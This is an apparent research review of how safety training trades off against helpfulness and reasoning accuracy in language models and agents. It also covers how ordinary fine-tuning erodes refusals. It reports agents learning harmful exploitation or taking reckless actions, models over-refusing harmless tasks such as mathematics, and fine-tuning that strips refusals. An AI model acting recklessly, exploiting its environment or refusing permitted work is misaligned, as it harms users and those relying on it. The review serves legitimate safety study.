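A possible explanation comes from *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026). If a model learns only from its own attempts, training can reinforce only what it already does. A safety-trained model rarely tries harmful actions, so they seldom earn a reward. In one of the paper's test environments, two models without safety training learned harmful exploitation, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or none, but the direction of the effect depended on the environment. This explanation fits the desktop agent better than Plaut's models, which learned from other models' runs and so saw reckless actions succeed even if they would not have tried them.

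Plaut suggests that several strategies may be equally helpful and that safety training moves a model towards a safe one, which later helpfulness training doesn't change because the others are no more helpful. If so, helpfulness should have recovered while safety stayed high, but on average helpfulness recovered very little.

Plaut also contrasts the result with earlier findings on chat models, but *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar asymmetry in Llama 3.1 8B, trained in two stages on the chat comparisons of Bai and colleagues. They measured the share of answer pairs on which training had strengthened the model's preference for the better answer, so the untrained model scores 50%. On harmlessness pairs, the share was 67.0% after harmlessness training, 61.4% after subsequent helpfulness training, and 41.1% after helpfulness training alone. Plaut's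 formula gives a persistence of 78% for harmlessness and 62% for helpfulness. On a second dataset, with a stronger harmlessness signal, the figures are 101% and 38%.

Bhandari and colleagues used a single seed. They also scored existing answers instead of having the model write new ones, so they did not test whether it would still refuse a harmful request. Even so, safety training that lasts through later training does not seem to be limited to agents. How much safety a model loses may depend more on what the later training teaches than on whether the model is an agent.

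### A straight line is no better than a coin toss

When training included safety, every resulting version of the four models was safer and less helpful than the original, based on scores averaged over the two evaluators. Across all models, kinds of training and values of β, the changes in safety and helpfulness scores lie close to a downward line, which accounts for about three quarters of the variation (R² = 0.77). Plaut calls this an approximately linear Pareto frontier.

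A straight frontier is a weak result, because choosing at random between the helpfulness-only and safety-only models for each task also produces a straight line. Using the helpfulness-only model for a quarter of the tasks and the safety-only model for the rest would give average scores of 1.67 for helpfulness and 2.16 for safety. Training on both aims at once gave 1.67 and 2.13. Training on safety and then helpfulness was also about level with such a mix, while the reverse order was 0.14 below it. At β = 0.1, the results ranged from 0.15 below the mixing line to 0.10 above it. On average, combined training moved the models along the line between the two extremes and did not shift the frontier.

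The training data contained better strategies. According to Plaut, an agent usually scores perfectly on safety and highly on helpfulness if it gathers information with its tools and then offers the user clear options without acting. In the Metformin task, an agent could report the current dose of 1,000 mg twice a day and ask which of several higher doses the doctor wants. The safety-trained Qwen model wrote a request for the patient's details but ended the run in the same step, so the tool never carried out the request.

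The rule for selecting pairs helps explain why training on both aims at once failed to teach this strategy. Because the average score had to differ by at least 2 and cannot exceed 3, every rejected run had an average of 1 or less. The run with the guessed dose, which scored 1 and 3, has an average of 2, so it could never appear as a rejected run. Neither could a run that accomplished the task but caused severe harm, since its scores of 3 and 0 average 1.5. The combined data therefore never paired a careful success with a reckless one, which is the comparison that teaches the difference. A minimum difference of 1 would have allowed the run with the guessed dose to be rejected in favor of a perfect run, and would also have produced more pairs. Plaut compensated for the smaller dataset by going through it three times instead of once, but this didn't add the missing comparison.

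The same rule makes the drop in helpfulness, from 2.22 to 1.67, more surprising. An average difference of at least 2 means that the two scores differ by at least 4 in total. Neither score can differ by more than 3, so the preferred run was always better on both. The models may have learned the easiest habit that many of the preferred runs shared, such as stopping before a risky step, without learning to do the useful work that came before it.

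The averages also hide a large difference between the two halves of the experiment. The table shows the effect of training for both aims at once, with β = 0.05, averaged over the four models.

| Scores used for training | Evaluator in the test | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Qwen 3 32B | 2.41 → 1.51 | 1.57 → 2.49 |
| Qwen 3 32B | GPT-5 mini | 2.02 → 1.83 | 1.13 → 1.78 |

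In the second row, combined training scored about 0.2 points higher on safety than the mixing line for the same half of the experiment, and some individual models improved on both scores. Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 1.84 to 1.92 on helpfulness and from 1.06 to 1.46 on safety. Phi 4, trained on helpfulness and then safety at β = 0.1, rose from 2.20 to 2.30 on helpfulness and from 1.30 to 2.02 on safety. If these gains are real, they shift the measured frontier slightly. The helpfulness gains are small enough to be noise, but the safety gains are harder to dismiss. Because the training scores and the test evaluator changed together, the experiment cannot show which made the difference.

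### Models that score well on both

Among the models that Plaut used to collect runs but did not retrain, the safer ones were not generally less helpful. The table shows some of their scores, as judged by Qwen 3 32B.

| Model | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.49 | 2.62 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.60 | 1.77 |
| Qwen 3 32B (with reasoning) | 2.81 | 1.73 |
| Phi 4 | 2.69 | 1.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.25 | 1.39 |
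| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.39 | 1.23 |

GPT-5 beats Llama 3.1 8B on both helpfulness and safety. Across all the untrained models in this table, the two tend to rise together, with a correlation of about +0.4 using Qwen's scores and +0.5 using GPT-5 mini's. Among the retrained versions of Llama, however, gains in one come with losses in the other. These patterns are compatible because retraining moves a model along its own curve, and different models have different curves.

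GPT-5's scores also show that an agent can do these tasks without falling on the line, but not whether a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters could do as well. Plaut suggests that each model has a fixed level of capability, which this kind of training can only redirect. But looking up a record and presenting options is a simple strategy, and these models could already use the tools.

Greater capability alone does not explain GPT-5's safety. Qwen 3 32B was the most helpful model in the table but scored 0.89 lower than GPT-5 on safety, and GPT-4.1 was slightly more helpful than GPT-5 but much less safe. The developers' training methods differ in too many ways for these scores to show why GPT-5 was safer, and wider comparisons of models have the same problem.

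### Other data and other training methods

Plaut tested one benchmark, with simulated tools, and one training method. All runs used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added parameters. Quadrupling the number of added parameters, from rank 16 to rank 64, changed little. Persistence was 80% at β = 0.05 and 92% at β = 0.1, and R² was 0.75. The line therefore does not depend on the rank, but updating all of a model's weights or using reinforcement learning could give a different result.

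The choice of training examples may matter more than the algorithm. Kang and colleagues built pairs of desktop tasks with the same goal, one ordinary and one with an added hazard, such as a deceptive pop-up or a phishing page, that could still be completed safely. They trained agents on successful runs of both kinds, plus a smaller set of refusals of requests that were harmful in themselves. The refusals accounted for most of the improvement in avoiding attacks. But among agents that avoided attacks at similar rates, those also trained on examples of working around a hazard completed more tasks.

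Showing the agent how to continue safely, as well as when to stop, increased its task success at equal safety, which shifted the measured frontier. The evidence is still indirect because the two scores come from different benchmarks. OSWorld measures success on ordinary desktop tasks, while OS-BLIND measures attack avoidance when harmless-looking instructions can lead to harm. An agent can do well on OS-BLIND just by stopping, so neither score measures whether it finishes a hazardous task safely. ToolEmu has the advantage of scoring helpfulness and safety on the same run.

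Reinforcement learning can also teach an agent to ask before it acts. *RUBAS* (2026) trains agents with separate ratings for the safety of their actions and for their helpfulness. In one example, a user asks the agent to clear unnecessary files, much like a ToolEmu request to free up disk space. Most agents trained by other methods deleted files immediately, while the *RUBAS* agent identified the risk and asked for confirmation. Plaut's safety training produced the same behaviour in the Metformin task. On ToolEmu, asking for confirmation would probably receive the same mixed score, since no user is there to answer.

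## Safety training that costs reasoning models accuracy

Safety training can lower a model's scores on tasks that involve no danger, such as mathematics problems. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax or the safety tax. It differs from the helpfulness an agent loses when it stops to ask for a missing dose, because that task itself called for caution.

The idea that aligned models may be weaker than unaligned ones goes back to Askell and colleagues (2021), according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues applied RLHF to OpenAI's InstructGPT models and found what Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, calls "minimal regressions" on language tests. Bai and colleagues reported the same year that only their smaller models lost general ability. Lin and colleagues (2024)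 measured how task performance varied with alignment reward, and got the best tradeoff by averaging a model's weights from before and after training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists translation, reading comprehension and question answering among the abilities that suffered.

The survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which assumes the answer to the question that experiments are meant to settle. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use a more neutral definition:

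tax = max(0, accuracy before safety training − accuracy after it)

The tax is zero if accuracy stays the same or rises.

A mathematics problem contains nothing for a model to refuse. As with the chat models, a perfect filter that sent harmful requests to the safety-trained copy and all others to the original would avoid any loss of accuracy. The loss therefore comes either from a flaw in the training or from difficulty in fitting both abilities into one set of weights, not from the task itself.

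### The losses that Huang and colleagues measured

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Their main model was s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model trained on examples of worked reasoning. They trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, going through the data five times and updating all the weights.

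They compared two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, the chain of thought is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The other is a sample from SafeChain, an existing dataset in which a larger reasoning model generates a long chain of thought about each request before responding. The table shows accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). The last column shows the share of 1,000 harmful test questions that received a harmful answer.

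| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training raised average accuracy by 23 points but more than tripled the rate of harmful answers. Safety training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, leaving it below that of the chat model without reasoning training. Safety training with SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points but left almost a third of the answers harmful.

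The SafeChain version of s1.1-32B reached 56% accuracy. Randomly sending half of all requests to the original model and the rest to the DirectRefusal version would give about the same rate of harmful answers, but an average accuracy of 48%. DirectRefusal's extra safety therefore came with a large loss of accuracy, though the two datasets differ too much for their results to count as points on one curve.

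Huang and colleagues also trained two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model. With DirectRefusal, both lost about 15 points on GPQA. With SafeChain, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1 point, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost 8 points with no gain in safety, as its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Huang and colleagues suggested that the DeepSeek model lost so little accuracy because a DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain responses, which were therefore close to the way the model in training already wrote. The developers of SafeChain had reported that their data improved reasoning on some tests, which contradicts the losses in the table. The results may differ because Huang and colleagues used only harmful questions, whereas the full dataset also contains harmless ones.

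DirectRefusal is flawed as training data because every example teaches the model to think for one sentence and then decline. Xie and colleagues found that models trained on it kept repeating this sentence in response to harmless questions. They also blame this repetition for the low similarity between the models' mathematics answers before and after training. If they are right, the models lost some of their accuracy because they refused to do mathematics, and they may still have the underlying ability.

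### Safety data in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues, whose group includes the first author of *Safety Tax*, tested the idea that unfamiliar writing causes the loss of accuracy. Their method, DGR, has the model being trained restate each chain of thought and answer in its own words. Restatements that ramble or comment on the instructions are replaced with the original text. The table shows results for s1.1-7B, a smaller model from the same family as Huang and colleagues' main model. R1-ACT and STAR-1 are two other sets of about 1,000 safety examples. The safety score is the average share of safe responses on three tests.

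| Safety data | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, restated text | Safety, original text | Safety, restated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – | 38.3% | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Restating the training text removed 77% of the accuracy loss for DirectRefusal, 58% for R1-ACT and 20% for STAR-1, with little or no loss of safety. On the 32-billion-parameter model, DirectRefusal lowered accuracy from 68.4% to 47.0% in its original wording and to 60.1% when restated. These results improve the measured tradeoff between accuracy and safety, since the model and the harmful questions stayed the same.

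The remaining accuracy loss disappeared when Xie and colleagues also limited how much training could change the model. With QLoRA, a low-memory form of LoRA, and restated DirectRefusal examples, s1.1-7B reached 59.2% accuracy and 98.7% safety. It beat the original model on both scores, so the 39-point loss in the table was not necessary for that level of safety. The QLoRA run with unrestated examples is not a useful comparison because its scores on all three safety tests match the untrained model's to the decimal, so the training apparently had no effect.

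Accuracy differences of a few points mean little in these results, but the 30-point recovery on DirectRefusal is too large to dismiss. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens (word fragments) for thinking and answering combined, and s1.1-7B scored only 28.7% on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, half the score of an ordinary Qwen chat model of the same size. The limit probably cut off many answers. In two further experiments with apparently identical set-ups, training on 600 unrestated examples gave an accuracy of 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other.

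Models learned to refuse from very little data. Ten DirectRefusal examples raised average safety from 38.3% to 89.3%, and the other 990 added only 10 points. In a separate test, accuracy kept falling as the number of examples grew from 100 to 600. A developer who trains on all 1,000 examples may therefore gain most of the safety early and lose much of the accuracy later. Xie and colleagues tested the ten-example models for safety and over-refusal but not for reasoning, so the effect of the first ten examples on accuracy is still unknown.

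Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, had the model write its own safety training data. They put an instruction before each harmful request, stating that the request was harmful and that the model should refuse. The model then reasoned its way to a refusal, and a separate safety classifier discarded unsafe responses. The model answered harmless requests without the instruction. They then trained the model on these responses with the instruction removed, so that it would learn to refuse without being told to.

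They give a mathematical reason for using the model's own responses. Let p be the original model's distribution of responses to a request, and α the share that the classifier accepts. Let p⁺ be the accepted responses in their original proportions, and r any distribution that contains only accepted responses. Then:

KL(r, p) = −log α + KL(r, p⁺)

The first term is the smallest possible change. It equals log 2, or about 0.69, if the classifier accepts half of the model's responses. The second term measures how far the training responses differ from what the model would have written anyway, and it is zero only when r equals p⁺. Text from another model usually makes the second term positive. The added instruction also makes it positive on harmful requests, but Lee and colleagues expected a smaller effect.

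Seven models were trained with LoRA. Accuracy in the table is an average over four reasoning tests. The last two columns give a failure rate, which is the average of the harmful-answer rates on three tests and the over-refusal rate on a fourth.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 48.2% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 64.9% | 64.4% | 35.3% | 17.4% |
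| Qwen3 4B | 74.5% | 77.2% | 22.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.1% | 78.4% | 19.6% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 53.8% | 57.3% | 50.2% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 69.2% | 69.6% | 43.7% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 67.7% | 67.6% | 39.1% | 19.1% |

All seven models became safer, and none lost more than 1 point of accuracy. But the gain in accuracy on Qwen3 8B is doubtful. It comes mostly from GPQA, where the original model scored 50.7%, lower than the 4B model. All six safety methods that Lee and colleagues compared raised this score to between 58% and 61%, and another group measured the original model at 59.5%. The 50.7% score was probably too low for a reason unrelated to reasoning ability. If the original model had scored 59.5%, average accuracy would have been 78.3% before safety training and 78.4% after.

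Swapping safety data between two small models gives clearer evidence that the source of the text matters. Qwen3 1.7B lost 22.6 points of accuracy when trained on data generated by DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, but only half a point when trained on its own. The two models are almost the same size and generated their data under the same kind of instruction, so the loss cannot come from a teacher too advanced for its student.

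LoRA also seems to have protected accuracy. In the same experiments, training on DirectRefusal changed average accuracy by between −4.7 and +1.9 points, compared with a 31-point loss on s1.1-32B. Safety also improved less. On one test of harmful requests, Qwen3 8B still gave harmful answers 24% of the time, down from 35%. The smaller accuracy loss may therefore partly reflect a smaller safety gain rather than a better tradeoff.

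### Reinforcement learning in place of imitation

All of these models learned by imitating written examples. Huang and colleagues left open whether reinforcement learning would have the same effect. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, December 2025) compared the two methods. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own responses to the harmful requests from STAR-1 and was rewarded according to an existing reward model. The table compares this with imitation training on three datasets. Accuracy is the average score on the paper's four reasoning tests, and refusal is the share of risky AIR-Bench requests that the model declined.

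| Training | DeepSeek 7B accuracy | DeepSeek 7B refusal | Qwen3 8B accuracy | Qwen3 8B refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 26% | 67.7% | 40% |
| Imitation, R2D-R1 | 50.6% | 41% | 59.9% | 43% |
| Imitation, SafeChain | 52.7% | 25% | 64.7% | 29% |
| Imitation, STAR-1 | 54.5% | 59% | 68.1% | 51% |
| Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 requests | 55.9% | 66% | 68.5% | 58% |

Reinforcement learning gave the best average accuracy and the most refusals on both models. Imitation training on STAR-1 did not lower average accuracy either. The choice between imitation and reinforcement learning changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points, while the choice of dataset for imitation changed it by up to 8 points. Training on SafeChain again made both models less accurate without making them refuse more.

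One score, Qwen3 8B's on GPQA, still fell under reinforcement learning, from 59.5% to 58.3%, a difference of two or three questions out of 198. The refusal rate could also include some unnecessary refusals, since answering earns no credit on AIR-Bench.

Jia and colleagues suggest that imitation makes a model explore fewer lines of thought. They measured the model's uncertainty at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where a chain of thought often changes direction. On competition mathematics, this uncertainty fell from 3.12 to 2.73 after imitation of STAR-1, but only to 3.00 after reinforcement learning. However, accuracy on the same competition rose slightly after imitation, from 46.3% to 46.9%, so the drop in uncertainty did not come with a loss of accuracy there.

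A simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning, like self-written data, trains the model on its own responses. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3 0.6B. Reinforcement learning gave 45.7% accuracy and a 37.0% failure rate after 21.3 hours of training. Their method, which trains on self-written data and adds a penalty for drifting from the original model on harmless requests, gave 45.5% accuracy and a 26.4% failure rate after 3.5 hours. If both approaches avoid the accuracy loss for the same reason, imitation lowers accuracy mainly when the model didn't write the examples itself.

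### Updates that avoid the directions of other abilities

Another group of methods changes the training update rather than the data. A training step that improves safety may also make the model worse at something else. Developers have long countered this by mixing general data into safety training, as Ouyang and colleagues did, but the extra data takes more computation. Projection methods instead calculate which directions affect general ability and remove them from the safety update.

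Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, call their version OGPSA. It calculates a gradient on about 200 examples of helpful answers and another on 200 examples of truthful answers, then converts them into perpendicular directions u₁ and u₂ of length 1. From each safety gradient g, it subtracts the parts that lie along these directions:

new g = g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂

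A small step along the new gradient leaves both general scores unchanged to a first approximation. The directions shift as the weights change, so OGPSA recalculates them every few steps.

The paper's main measure is the average percentage change over ten tests. This can be misleading because some scores start very low. A fall from 3.3% to 0.8% on the factual test SimpleQA counts as a 76% loss, far more than a fall from 64% to 57% in following instructions. The table instead uses plain averages of the four safety tests and the six general ones. Training had two stages, imitation and then DPO.

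| Model | Training | Safety | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 55.8% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary | 88.4% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | OGPSA | 87.8% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 62.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 79.7% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | OGPSA | 80.0% | 47.9% |

OGPSA prevented 63% of the ability loss from safety training on Qwen and 78% on Llama, with nearly the same average safety. Both methods used the same safety data, so the ordinary update had been reducing ability unnecessarily. However, these are ordinary chat models rather than reasoning models, and Llama's safety score fell from 59% to 46% on one of the four tests.

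Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) apply a similar projection, NSPO, to reinforcement learning in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*. They report leading safety scores without a loss of accuracy on general tasks, using 40% of a public safety dataset. According to Young, the losses were under 1% on most tests, except those in mathematics and coding. Reasoning models are used mostly for such tasks, so losses there matter more than the average loss.

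SAVeR², from November 2026, combines projection with reinforcement learning on reasoning models. The model first imitates 100 examples that teach it to assess each request before answering. During reinforcement learning, GPT-4o grades its responses to harmful requests on four points: whether the reasoning identifies the danger, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether they agree, and whether the refusal offers useful advice. This stage also includes mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a program can check. The developers call all these rewards verifiable, although the safety grades are GPT-4o's judgement.

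When the safety gradient points partly against the reasoning gradient, SAVeR² removes the conflicting part. Otherwise, it leaves the safety gradient unchanged. OGPSA always removes the shared part, even when the safety step would also have improved general ability. Sun, Liu and colleagues prove that their rule causes no loss of reasoning to first order, and that the remaining loss is bounded by the sum of the squared step sizes.

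After safety training, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average safety rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while its average accuracy on five tests fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. The 1.5-billion version gained 1.5 points of accuracy, and the 14-billion version gained 0.5. The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 lost 1.3 points on a general-knowledge test.

The 7-billion-parameter model still lost 6 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, falling from 39.8% to 33.7%. The published scores fit a test of 166 problems, so the drop is ten problems and could be chance. But every other safety method in the comparison also lowered the score, by 4 to 10 points. The projection did little to prevent the loss, since the score without it was 32.5%, two problems lower.

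The mathematics and programming tasks make it hard to judge how much the safety training lowers accuracy. If this extra practice alone would have raised accuracy by 3 points, an unchanged score would mean the safety training lowered it by 3 points. In their proof, Sun, Liu and colleagues compare each step with one that trains only reasoning, but their main results use the original model as the baseline. Comparison with a copy trained on the same mathematics and programming tasks, without the safety data, would show how much the safety training lowered accuracy.

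### A tradeoff described by one angle

Young asks what the tax would look like if safety and capability each had a direction inside a model. A language model represents the text it processes as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving this point in one direction makes the response safer and moving it in another makes the model more capable. The angle between the two directions is α, and safety training can move the point a distance of at most B.

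Only the plane that contains both directions matters, because movement at right angles to that plane changes neither score. Let the horizontal axis of this plane be the capability direction. A move of x horizontally and y vertically then has these effects:

ΔC = x

ΔS = x cos α + y sin α

Here ΔC is the change in capability and ΔS the change in safety. The distance limit requires x² + y² ≤ B². For a given ΔC, safety is highest when y is as large as the limit allows, which is √(B² − ΔC²). Substituting this gives the frontier:

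ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

The table shows the best safety gain for several changes in capability when B = 1.

| Change in capability | α = 120° | α = 90° | α = 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| +0.25 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| −0.25 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

At 120°, the directions partly conflict. Safety can rise by 0.87 with no loss of capability, but the last 0.13 lowers capability by 0.5. A developer who accepts 99% of the maximum safety gain loses 0.37 of capability, and one who accepts 95% loses only 0.20. In such a model, training until harmful answers almost vanish would reduce capability far more than stopping slightly earlier.

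At 60°, maximizing safety also raises capability by 0.5. Both scores could improve because the original model was not on the frontier. A tradeoff begins only once safety reaches its maximum, where raising the capability gain from 0.5 to 1 would reduce the safety gain from 1 to 0.5. An update that keeps capability fixed, as OGPSA tries to do, would stop at a safety gain of 0.87 and miss the capability improvement, which SAVeR²'s rule would keep.

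Young measures the tax with a single rate, cos² α. The rate gives the correct amount of free safety, 0.87 at both 120° and 60°, but it does not distinguish the conflict at 120° from the mutual gain at 60°. It is 0.25 in both cases because squaring removes the minus sign. The same problem affects Young's description of the extremes. Young calls the tradeoff at α = 0 "linear and unavoidable", but the formula there reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. The unavoidable tradeoff is at 180°, where ΔS = −ΔC. Reporting cos α instead would fix this by keeping the sign.

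### The model's assumptions and its prediction about scale

The formula assumes that safety and capability each correspond to a fixed direction, that the change is small, and that the distance limit is the same in every direction, although Young shows how to relax this last assumption. It describes an average over many inputs, so it does not cover attackers who search for the worst case. ΔS and ΔC are distances inside the network, and the formula does not convert them into percentage points on a test.

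Young predicts that the part of the tax caused by accidental overlap between safety and other abilities shrinks in wider models, provided that the number of abilities grows more slowly than the number of dimensions. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so even unrelated features overlap slightly. For two random directions in d dimensions, cos² α averages 1/d, so m abilities that overlap with safety only by accident add about m/d to the tax rate. With 100 such abilities, that is 0.1 in a model with 1,000 dimensions and 0.025 in one with 4,000.

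Another part of the tax would remain at any model size, where safety and an ability depend on the same knowledge. Young's example is persuasive writing, which uses the same skills as manipulation. Young proposes separating the two parts by measuring the tax on each task across models of increasing width. If the tax kept falling, it would be accidental, whereas leveling off would indicate a real conflict.

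The assumption of fixed directions has some support. Young cites earlier experiments in which a single direction largely controlled whether a model refused. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) moved the internal state of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model away from unsafe directions as it answered. Unsafe outputs fell by 41% on average, and the model kept 97.7% of its accuracy on three general tests. But the directions change during training. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues calculated OGPSA's directions only once, the protection for factual accuracy disappeared.

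Young ran no experiments and leaves testing the prediction about scale to future work. Results from other studies are mixed. With DirectRefusal, s1.1-7B lost 47 points on the three tests that Xie and colleagues used at both sizes, and the 32-billion-parameter version lost 26. With self-written data, the smaller Qwen3 models lost a little accuracy and the larger ones gained, but among the DeepSeek models, the smallest gained most. In Sun, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary imitation lowered instruction-following scores by 5 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 3 at 3 billion and 7 at 7 billion.

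None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the angle between a model's safety and capability directions. A model can lose less accuracy because those directions conflict less or because training changed it less. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure the directions before training and then compare models of different widths at the same gain in safety.

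## Ordinary fine-tuning that suddenly erodes refusals

Training a model for either safety or ability can lower the other. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. A company may fine-tune a chat model on only harmless examples and then find that it answers harmful requests it used to refuse.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured this in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B. They trained the models for a single pass through public datasets of ordinary questions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table shows the share of answers graded 5 before and after training.

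| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | – | 0% → 18.8% |

Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally eroded refusals more, so the erosion depends on the training settings as well as the data. More epochs did not always add harm, perhaps because overtrained models became worse at answering anything. Mixing 250 refusal examples into Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 21.8%, but 1,000 examples did no better, at 22.1%. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among those where refusals were weakest, so a developer who tests only one kind of request could miss the erosion.

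### Whether the loss is a cliff

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on harmless instructions. Even their smallest dataset raised the share of harmful answers from under 8% to well over half, and the share stayed in the same range with fifty times as much data. Safety still dropped substantially when they filtered the data to reduce conflict with safety training.

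Knowledge fell more slowly. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the standard Llama model dropped from 69% to 55% with the smallest dataset and to 28% with the largest, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The smallest dataset had already erased nearly a third of Llama's lead over guessing, though Guo and colleagues call the early loss of ability mild. Qwen lost only 5 points with that dataset.

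Refusals seem to drop suddenly when plotted against the amount of data. But there are no measurements between the original model and the smallest dataset, so the drop could be gradual within that interval. The refusal rate can also make a gradual change look abrupt. Suppose the probability that an answer begins with a refusal falls from 0.9 to 0.7, 0.55 and then 0.45, and the remaining probability belongs to a single compliant opening. A model that always picks the most likely opening would refuse at the first three values and comply at the fourth. Qi and colleagues tested their models with settings of this kind. Tracking the probability of refusal would warn a developer earlier than counting refusals.

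Guo and colleagues found that the internal signal for refusal survived fine-tuning but the signal for compliance had overtaken it. Copying the final layer's state from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of refusal's lost lead over compliance. They take this as evidence that the final layer caused the change. However, the model does little more than convert that state into word scores to choose the first word of its answer, so copying it was almost bound to restore refusal.

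Refusals were easy to restore, which is better evidence that the model had not forgotten which requests were harmful. Ten safety examples reduced harmful answers to zero after training on the smallest dataset, and fifty did so after training on the largest. The model could also reach zero by refusing too many requests, so a developer who makes this repair should check that it still answers harmless ones.

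### The fourth-power argument

A mathematical theory from 2026 holds that the loss is smooth but starts so slowly that it looks sudden. Let Δ be the change in the model's weights since fine-tuning began. If the model starts at a point where no small change can make it safer, then for small changes:

loss of safety ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

The loss is the fall in the average log-probability of safe answers. F is the Fisher information matrix, which here measures how strongly each change in the weights alters those answers. The theory assumes that only a few directions of weight change have a large effect.

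If there were 100 of these sensitive directions among a billion, a random change would almost miss them. Fine-tuning may also miss them at first, if its gradient g is perpendicular to them. But the gradient changes as the weights move. After training for a time t:

Δ = −t g + (t²/2) H g + smaller terms

H contains the second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss and describes its curvature. The first term stays out of the sensitive directions, but curvature can bend the path into them. Let γ be the size of the part of Hg that lies in those directions, weighted by their sensitivity. The harmful drift is then about γt²/2, and the loss of safety is half its square:

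loss of safety ≈ ½ × (γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time multiplies this loss by 16. If a run followed the formula to the end, only 0.01% of the final loss would have occurred a tenth of the way through, and 6% by the halfway point. Half of the loss would come in the last 16% of the run. An early test that found no loss would therefore be weak evidence about the finished model, so tests should continue until training ends.

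In the theory, the fourth power is a minimum rate for an initial period of unknown length. If the gradient points partly towards the sensitive directions from the start, the loss grows with the square of time, which is faster at first. The derivation assumes infinitely small training steps, but real training takes finite steps on small batches. The published proof also has a gap because it allows an error that grows as t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The prediction therefore needs a further condition that keeps this error small.

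Tests of the theory used Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B and scored harmfulness from 1 to 5. After full fine-tuning on three harmless datasets, Qwen's score rose from 1.24 to between 2.15 and 3.42, and Llama's from 1.11 to between 1.38 and 1.77. School mathematics problems raised Qwen's score the most and Llama's the least, so the subject of the data predicts the risk poorly. Across harmless and riskier datasets, models with higher harmfulness scores had usually moved further in the sensitive directions, but this pattern did not hold for models trained with LoRA.

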